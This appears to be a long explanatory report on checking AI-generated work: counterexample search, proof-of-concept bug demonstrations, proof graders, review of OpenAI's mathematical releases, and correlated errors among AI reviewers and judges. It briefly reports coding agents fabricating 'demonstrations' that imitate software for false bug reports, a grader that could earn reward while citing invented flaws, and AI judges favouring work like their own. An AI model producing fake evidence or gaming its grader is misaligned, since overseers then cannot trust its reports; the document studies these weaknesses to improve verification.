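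The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct program for comparison barely helped. At that time, requiring a counterexample for every reported bug would have filtered out almost all false alarms, but also more than 90% of these bugs.

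More recent success rates are much higher. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that can run the target program, calculate worst cases and write code that generates large inputs. Its targets were incorrect programs that had passed a weaker set of tests. It broke 64.8% of them with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini, and only 23.8% with DeepSeek's reasoning turned off. These programs differ from the ones Sinha and colleagues used, and the agent had more help, so better models explain only part of the rise from 9%.

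These counterexamples can also help catch other incorrect programs. When Shi and colleagues added them to an existing benchmark's tests, the share of incorrect programs that the tests rejected rose from about 85% to 96%. They also found that some incorrect programs had failed the original tests only on inputs that the problem didn't allow, which even a correct program doesn't have to handle.

Most software comes with neither a known correct version nor a precise list of allowed inputs. A reviewer can still write a failing test, but the test may be wrong, so it counts as evidence against the code only once someone has established that correct code would pass it. In the SWE-bench audit reported in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), most of the model-written repair tests were wrong. A model also judged whether each test would block a particular wrong fix,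 and it judged that the test would in 92 cases. Running the tests could settle 61 of those cases, and the model was wrong in 30 of those 61.

### Working demonstrations in real software

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a *proof of concept*, a script or input that triggers the suspected bug in the real program. The researchers gave coding agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports about software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and asked for either a working proof of concept or a statement that none was possible. They then checked each proof of concept by hand.

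| Agent | 96 true reports: valid demonstration | 96 true reports: none or invalid | 96 false reports: rejected | 96 false reports: invalid demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 53 | 4 | 92 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 34 | 82 | 14 |
| Codex | 47 | 49 | 14 | 82 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 35 | 92 | 4 |

The ordinary agents produced a "demonstration" for nearly every false report. Some of these were separate programs that imitated the software instead of running the code in question. So asking for a demonstration doesn't remove many false alarms unless somebody checks it.

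AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. One checks the facts in the bug report, and another writes the demonstration and runs it. A third, which doesn't see the second agent's reasoning, decides what signal the bug should produce and repeats the run in a fresh environment. According to one bug report, a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits and could overflow. The third agent worked out which error message this should trigger, ran the demonstration in several ways, and rejected it because the message never appeared.

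However, AnyPoC failed to demonstrate about a third of the true bugs. The real share may be larger, because half of the reports came from Zhao and colleagues' own bug-finding campaign, and the false reports in that half were ones that AnyPoC had already rejected. In the other half, which came from outside users, AnyPoC produced valid demonstrations for only 24 of 48 true bugs with Claude Code and 26 with Codex. Some bugs are hard to demonstrate because they need special hardware or a rare sequence of events, and the checking agent also rejects demonstrations that depend on unrealistic settings.

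This may still be a good tradeoff for a team with far more reports than it can read. The campaign produced roughly 2,700 candidate reports, most of them false or duplicates. With AnyPoC's help, three of the researchers identified 121 new bugs among them. Developers have confirmed 108 of these, and the other 13 are pending.

### When the search finds nothing

Zhao and colleagues assume that a valid demonstration shows a bug is real, but that the lack of one doesn't rule the bug out. A failed search still lowers the odds of a defect, as a pass did in the first worked example. If the search breaks a share s of defective programs and never reports a defect in a sound one, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a defect by 1 − s.

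Suppose 20% of programs are defective. If a reviewer that breaks 9% of defective programs fails to break a program, the probability that the program is defective is still 18.5%. With a reviewer that breaks 65% of them, the probability falls to 8%. These two rates are close to the best results on the contest programs above, but they may be quite wrong for a payment system or a compiler. A team using this calculation has to measure its reviewer's rate on defects like its own.

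A reviewer run ten times will probably miss many of the same defects each time, so the ten runs don't multiply the odds by (1 − s)^10. A reviewer that uses a different model may miss different defects.

The value of a review also depends on whether the reviewer carried out the search. If it reports comparing the leap-year function with the calendar rule for every year from 1 to 4000, and someone can repeat the run, it has ruled out an error in those years. If it reports only "no issues found", it may have made the same comparison, or the program may never have started.

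## Checking written proofs and research reports

To check a written proof or a research report, someone has to read it, work out what each sentence claims, and supply the reasons the writer left out. They can't run it, the way a reviewer can run the leap-year function for 1900 to test it.

### Missing steps and fluent writing

Here are two claims about a whole number n, each with a short proof:

1. If n² is divisible by 12, then n is divisible by 6. Proof: n² is divisible by 4 and by 3, so n is divisible by 2 and by 3, and therefore by 6.
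2. If n² is divisible by 12, then n is divisible by 12. Proof: n² is divisible by 4 and by 3, so n is divisible by 4 and by 3, and therefore by 12.

The first proof is correct. The second is wrong, since 6² = 36 is divisible by 12 but 6 isn't. They look almost the same because both leave out the reasons for the middle step. In the first proof, n must be even if 4 divides n², because an odd number has an odd square, and 3 must divide n if it divides n², because 3 is prime. In the second, nothing justifies the step from "4 divides n²" to "4 divides n", but a reader finds that out only by looking for a reason. Lean would require a reason in both proofs.

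Research proofs leave out much more detail. The First Proof challenge, held in February 2026, consisted of ten research-level problems. OpenAI tried all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts began to question some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they could read them, and that proper vetting would take days.

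Referees could once take fluent writing about a specialised field as a sign that the writer had usually studied it, but a model can write fluently about a proof that doesn't work. Bad writing has also become a poor sign that a proof is wrong. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's October manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, Infobae reports. But Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results in that release to be correct or fixable, so a referee who rejected papers for their style would probably reject many true theorems.

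### A grader and a critic

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, trained a model to grade written proofs. The grader lists the flaws it finds and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Experts had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and in training the grader's reward depended on how close it came to their scores:

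$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here, s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's. A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 earns half the reward.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of flaws. Suppose the grader correctly gives a 0 to the second proof above and lists the valid step from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n" as the flaw. It would still earn the full reward, but an author who trusted its comments would repair the wrong step.

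Shao and colleagues therefore added a critic, called a meta-verifier. The critic reads the proof and the grader's comments, decides whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score, and marks the quality of the review. The grader's reward is multiplied by this mark, so inventing a flaw lowers the reward even when the score is right. On proofs held back from training, the average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the critic awarded those marks, so some of the rise could come from the grader learning to write reviews that the critic marks highly, whether or not they are better.

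Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so the critic can also replace some expert labour. To label a new proof, the researchers ran the grader many times and had the critic check each reported flaw repeatedly. A proof got a low score if a flaw held up. Otherwise it got a 1, which means only that repeated searches found no flaw that held up. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels.

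A proof-writing model trained with this grader solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, when allowed to use a lot of computation on each problem. These results suggest that the grader's verdicts were good enough to train a model, but they don't measure how often the grader is wrong. Competition problems also have short solutions that experts already know, unlike most research problems.

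Asking a general-purpose model for its opinion of a research paper can be much less informative. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent October results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or submit without a full expert audit. As reported, the model did not identify a faulty step.

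### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release consisted of 372 "families" of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean versions as it obtained them.

The 42% of main results with Lean versions is an upper limit on the share whose main theorem was machine-checked. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary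 5.4. A reader who saw the Lean code listed beside the paper could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture, when it had checked only the corollary.

For the rest, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the written one and compile the code. The Xena Project post says there is no reason to expect failures, but that as of 12 November people had not yet done these checks in many cases.

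None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October had a Lean version. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that the error had spread, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

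The 14 revisions included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix to an outdated citation. Lee wrote that some of the corrections addressed errors that had invalidated a paper's conclusions. Another 13 manuscripts had only their citations updated, according to 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026).

Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Both could be true if they found the same mistake separately. This matters for estimating how many errors remain. Three withdrawals would be mildly reassuring if an audit covered every manuscript, but almost no evidence about the others if a few experts came across the mistake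 in papers close to their own work.

Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November. The 17 papers withdrawn or revised in the first two days make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because few people had read the papers closely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified. He expects the community to take some time to accept the results.

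### What mathematicians objected to

Many of the objections were to how OpenAI published the results. Townsend thought it should have announced the papers with Lean versions first. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Others were more positive. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than OpenAI's earlier work had.

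Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help with checking as well as openness. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and about 3,600 of them led to no published result. Suppose the model would write a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve. If OpenAI didn't notice those 36 wrong proofs, they would make up about a tenth of the 372 published families. The same 1% would produce few wrong proofs if the model had attempted only 400 problems. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it had tried, but a list of the failures would let mathematicians see which kinds of problem the model often fails to solve and check its claimed solutions to similar problems more carefully.

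OpenAI also withheld its prompts and the computing time for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland would treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's account of how it got the proofs, but a proof can be checked without knowing where it came from.

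### The Yang–Mills review

A committee of physicists chaired by David Gross reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills result before release. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September and the Lean version to 16 October. The committee began with the Lean version. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and statements were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the written one.

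A week later they declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. They withheld the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Lean's kernel had checked the steps, so the remaining risk was mostly that the formal statement did not express the intended theorem.

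In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. A kernel would not have caught the weakness in the theorem or the missing credit.

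Passing these tests doesn't settle the dispute over whether the result meets the conditions of the Millennium Prize. Edward Witten and Arthur Jaffe wrote the official problem description, and Jaffe sits on the committee.

The secrecy was controversial too. The independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication. The committee defended a short, fixed delay, comparing it to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds submissions. But it accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. On 25 November it released everything it had, marked as unassessed, with a list of the known problems.

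*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the same blog that attacked the result earlier, objects that the month of secrecy stopped knowledgeable people from challenging misleading claims. It adds that the committee's assessments mostly compare the Lean code with the written claims, and that those covering OpenAI's related results in particle physics are highly incomplete. A reader's comment under the post makes a better point with a comparison to arXiv. arXiv holds back a paper's title and abstract along with the paper, whereas OpenAI's claim was public for the whole month and only the evidence was missing.

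### Four checks on a paragraph

Most research reports rest on sources and figures rather than proofs. A verifier can split the work into four questions. Does the source exist? Does it support the claim? Do the numbers recompute? Does the conclusion follow? The paragraph below is invented, but its source is real:

A Columbia University study in *The Lancet* found that one in 277 references in PubMed papers from early 2026 was fabricated, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. More fabricated references are therefore getting past peer reviewers.

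*The Lancet* published the study in May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. The invented paragraph gives neither the study's title nor the researchers' names, so a verifier might fail to find the study and wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist.

The claim doesn't match the source. The Columbia team found that one in 277 *papers* contained fabricated references. If each paper had 40 references and each affected paper had one fabrication, only about one reference in 11,000 would be fabricated. Both numbers in the sentence are correct, so a program that searched the source for "277" and "2,828" would find them and pass it. (A careful verifier would also open the study itself, since newspapers make mistakes.)

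The percentage is also wrong. Dividing 2,828 by 277 gives 10.21, so the 2026 rate is 1,021% *of* the 2023 rate, which is a rise of 921%.

Even after both corrections, it doesn't follow that reviewers got worse. The share of published papers with fabricated references depends on how often authors submit them and how often reviewers miss them. If ten times as many authors submitted fabricated references and reviewers caught the same proportion, the published share would rise about tenfold. To show that reviewers got worse, the report would need data on what they rejected.

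A corrected paragraph could pass all four checks and still mislead by omission. The same Columbia team published a second study in November, covering 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computer science. It found fabricated references in one paper in 435 in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023, a 3.7-fold rise. A report that cited only the medical study would exaggerate the problem in science as a whole.

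### How well the checks work

Those two studies also show that fabricated references are rare in published papers. The second study covered 21.6 million citations, or about 43 per paper, and a checker would have to go through almost 19,000 references for each paper that contains a fabrication. The best of the independent checkers that Kim and colleagues measured had a 5% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a checker would wrongly flag about 940 genuine references for each paper with a fabrication. An editor could reduce that number by looking up each flagged reference in several databases and asking the author for a copy of anything still missing.

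Looking up references should expose made-up ones, but some bad references are real publications. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a paper by researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information in which AI had made up 11 references. In another paper, on China's space industry, about 17 of 40 references contained errors, and one source was a Chinese government policy document on eye health. That document exists, so a checker would notice the problem only by comparing it with the sentence that cites it.

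Models have improved at finding other errors in papers, though no single test shows by how much. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91. A real but previously unnoticed error would count as a false alarm, so more of its reports may have been correct.

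Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had experts judge the reported mistakes instead. Their checker, based on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. The experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 5.9 per paper from 2025, most of them minor. The 83% is higher than the 6% partly because the model was better and partly because any genuine mistake counted as a success. Neither precision figure measures how many mistakes a checker missed.

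AI systems have also begun to critique human peer reviews. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A model privately suggested improvements to some of the reviews, for example where a comment was vague or had misunderstood the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, though a clearer review can still overlook a wrong result.

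### Exact checks and judgement

A program can take over some of this work completely, as long as somebody has already put the claim in a suitable form.

| Part of the check | What a program can settle | What somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Whether title, authors and identifier match a database record | Whether a missing record means a missing paper |
| The source supports the claim | Whether a quotation or number appears in it | Whether a paraphrase is fair and the number describes the same thing |
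| The numbers recompute | Arithmetic, and whole analyses if the data and code are available | Whether it was the right calculation |
| The conclusion follows | A formal proof of it from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold and whether evidence is missing |

Even an exact check can require a more powerful computer than most readers have. The Xena Project post describes how its writer tried to compile Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

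People must also check that a formalised argument's definitions are right, and there can be a great many of them. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions the statement depends on. The Xena Project post's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence against a mistake in the definitions that would make the theorem false, because a false statement couldn't have been proved, but not against one that would make the theorem too easy to prove.

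*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a project that connected two large Lean libraries. Guu uses the term *semantic debt* for definitions and results that people build on before anyone has checked what they mean. A library can keep compiling after a changed definition alters what its theorems claim. An expert's approval of a statement therefore applies only to the version they reviewed, and the statement needs another review whenever the definitions behind it change.

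## Independence: which differences between generator and verifier matter

A second expert who reviews the definitions in a Lean library is useful only for finding errors that the first one missed. The same is true of a model that reviews another model's code. How many of those errors it detects depends on what the two models have in common.

### Five kinds of independence

Suppose a model writes the leap-year function without the exception for century years. The table shows five ways to make a verifier independent of that model, and how each could still miss the bug.

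| Independence of | How the verifier differs | What could still hide the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Context | It reviews the function in a new session, without the conversation in which the generator explained its choices | It is the same model and may have the same wrong idea of the rule |
| Information | It gets the calendar rule from an almanac, while the generator had only the user's request | The almanac may be wrong |
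| Model | It is a different model | Both models may have learned from web pages that leave out the exception |
| Method | It runs the function for every year from 1 to 4000 and compares the results with a list | The list may come from a program with the same bug |
| Organisation | Another company does the review | Both companies may use the same model |

Running the verifier in a new session hides the generator's reasoning, which can mislead it, but often also hides the original request, which it needs. Without the request, the verifier can judge only whether the code looks sensible, so it can miss plausible errors such as treating every fourth year as a leap year.

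Verification standards have mostly relied on organisational independence. Ghanem describes how IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and systems, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, the verifiers use their own people and tools, the developers' managers don't direct them, and the developers don't control their budget (who pays verifiers also affects their incentives). A developer and a verifier can be separate companies that meet all these conditions and still license the same model, in which case they share its blind spots.

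Having different vendors is also weak evidence that a generator and verifier are independent. Vendors train on overlapping public data, and some models descend from a common base model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

In the system at HireNimbus, one agent writes code and another writes tests from the same contract. Sengupta and colleagues separate the two contexts simply by giving each agent its own job description and queue, with no shared conversation history. They say this is not formal independence, because models with similar training, or with the same incomplete contract, may miss the same things. They also have one model review the work in several roles, such as security reviewer and product reviewer. They don't count this as independence either,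 but it makes the model look at parts of the work it might otherwise skip.

### The chance that two checkers miss the same defect

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two checkers, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss a defect is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

To see why, we can score each defect 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it. A score with mean m has standard deviation √(m(1 − m)). The covariance of the two checkers' scores is the probability that both miss, minus m₁m₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula.

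The verifier in the first worked example missed 60 of 200 defective artifacts (30%). If a second verifier with the same miss rate also checks all 200, the number missed by both will be 18 when ρ is 0, 31 when ρ is 0.31, and all 60 when ρ is 1.

The middle value comes from measurements in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song had a model plant 150 errors in AI-written artifacts and counted how many several reviewers each found. A review by the model that had written the artifacts found 56, and a review by another company's model found 64. The two reviews had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65.

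The miss rates are 94/150 = 0.627 and 86/150 = 0.573. Independent reviewers would both miss 0.627 × 0.573 = 35.9% of the errors, or about 54, and find about 96 between them. The real reviewers both missed 43.3%, so

$$\rho = \frac{0.433 - 0.359}{0.484 \times 0.495} \approx 0.31$$

### Song's experiment

The 30 artifacts were ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all. Each had five planted errors. Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed them under ten conditions, with three runs each, for 900 sessions. A program compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors.

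One Opus review in a new session plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7 to 22 percentage points, so the mixed pair's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews combined, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer.

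Two GPT-5.4 reviews are a fairer comparison for the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where both sessions worked, the GPT-5.4 pair found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, but the difference was not significant. Using a weaker outside model did not help, since Gemini Flash had a lower F1 than Opus in a new session, whether or not it saw the original request.

Opus reviewed its own work about equally well with and without the original conversation. Its F1 was 27.1% in that conversation and 28.6% in a new session, and the difference was not significant. It also found much the same errors in both. On average, 60% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 52% for two reviews in new sessions and 37% to 46% for one review by Opus and one by an outside model. Only a second round of review in the original conversation did clearly worse than a new session,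 with an F1 of 21.7%.

Opus had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7% against 37.2% for the best outside reviewer, but on the tutorials every outside condition beat every Opus condition. Song didn't test either difference for significance. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms were reports that a tool or feature mentioned in the artifact didn't exist. A reviewer with different training may avoid some of the generator's mistakes but also lack some of its correct knowledge.

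These results come from one author's study, and its measurements are rough. The matching program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the reviewer described the wrong problem. The artifacts were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so a program that looked for Korean keywords may have undercounted what Opus found. The raw output of the Opus reviews no longer exists. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song describes the remaining Opus records as unverified. Both headline percentages are the highest from any combination of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30% to 43%.

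The design also leaves out the errors that matter most for independence, which are the mistakes a generator makes without noticing. Opus apparently planted the errors on instruction, and if a reviewer found a mistake Opus had made unknowingly, the matching program counted it as a false alarm. The experiment therefore shows that different reviewers find partly different planted errors, but not how well an outside reviewer finds the generator's own mistakes.

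### Why separate work goes wrong in the same places

Two checkers that share no training, tools or conversation can still tend to miss the same defects, because some defects are hard for every checker. Suppose half of all defects are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 50%. Each checker then misses 30% of defects overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both checkers miss the same 1% of easy defects and the same 25% of hard ones, or 13% of all defects. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict only 9%. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is about 0.19. Ghanem traces this argument to Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability.

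A well-known experiment from the 1980s found correlated failures in programs that people had written separately. *N-version programming* means running several separately written versions of a program and using the majority's answer, which is most reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, with no contact between them, worked from the same specification to write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs were run on a million random inputs. Individually they were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the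 Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of making inaccurate statements about what they had done.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. The study used the original specification, 23 models in five agent tools, and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

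Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

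The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent tools. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per trio when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two decent programs can outvote it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because two of their three programs contained the same mistake.

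One specification could be unusual, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) used 224 problems and twelve models, according to Ghanem's summary. The summary reports that programs from different models again failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The choice of models affected this much more than the programming language or the prompt did.

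### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

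Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could cause some of this overlap, because good models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found no public statement that the two are related.

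For verifiers, a more direct question is whether models make the same mistakes when they judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.391. For k judges, the *effective number of votes* is

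$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

When judges' votes have a correlation of 0.391, the average of nine votes is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the equivalent number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

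The nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, so their shared errors weren't just defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ten human annotators were worth about 4 to 6 votes on the same kind of task, so people also share errors, though fewer. The table adds results for other tasks from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which mainly tested models with downloadable weights.

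| Study and task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, main panel | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

None of these tasks is code review, where Kohli notes that the correlation may be different.

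Using a verifier from a different model family helps, but how much varies widely. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two models that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against 0.24 for different models. But Kohli found only a small gap, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. This fits the finding that accurate models make similar mistakes, and it is a problem for anyone who builds a panel by picking each company's best model. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

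### Models as judges of their own work

A judge without an answer key has to grade against its own answer. If it wrongly answers that 1900 was a leap year, it will mark that answer correct whoever wrote it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the judge's own company, and made more accurate models look worse.

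In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. They examined nine judges and 39 models on about 8,700 questions, measured how much each pair's mistakes overlapped, and had the judges grade free-text answers. All nine judges showed this bias, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

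Leaving out the judge's own answers doesn't remove the bias. Some of the bias probably comes from shared ignorance, which an answer key would fix. But Ghanem also cites a study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised their own writing and rated it more highly than people did. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. An answer key may not help with a preference for a familiar style.

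Other results suggest that models can be useful critics of their own work. Opus had the best F1 on its own code in Song's experiment, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4. Blain and Noiseux's models recognised most of their own vulnerable programs, and Adversarial Review worked with one model in every role. These studies asked models to look for faults, whereas the evidence of favouritism comes from asking for scores or verdicts, which leaves more room for leniency. Still, OpenAI's code reviewer had lower recall on AI-written code, as one would expect if it tended to miss some of the same faults as the generator.

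### What the different separations cost

A new session takes only one more call to a model the user already has. Song's results suggest that it doesn't achieve much alone, but it avoids a second round of review in the same conversation, which did worse. The verifier should normally still get the specification. Withholding the original request changed the outside models' F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, too little to justify using a reviewer that can't check whether the code does what the user wanted.

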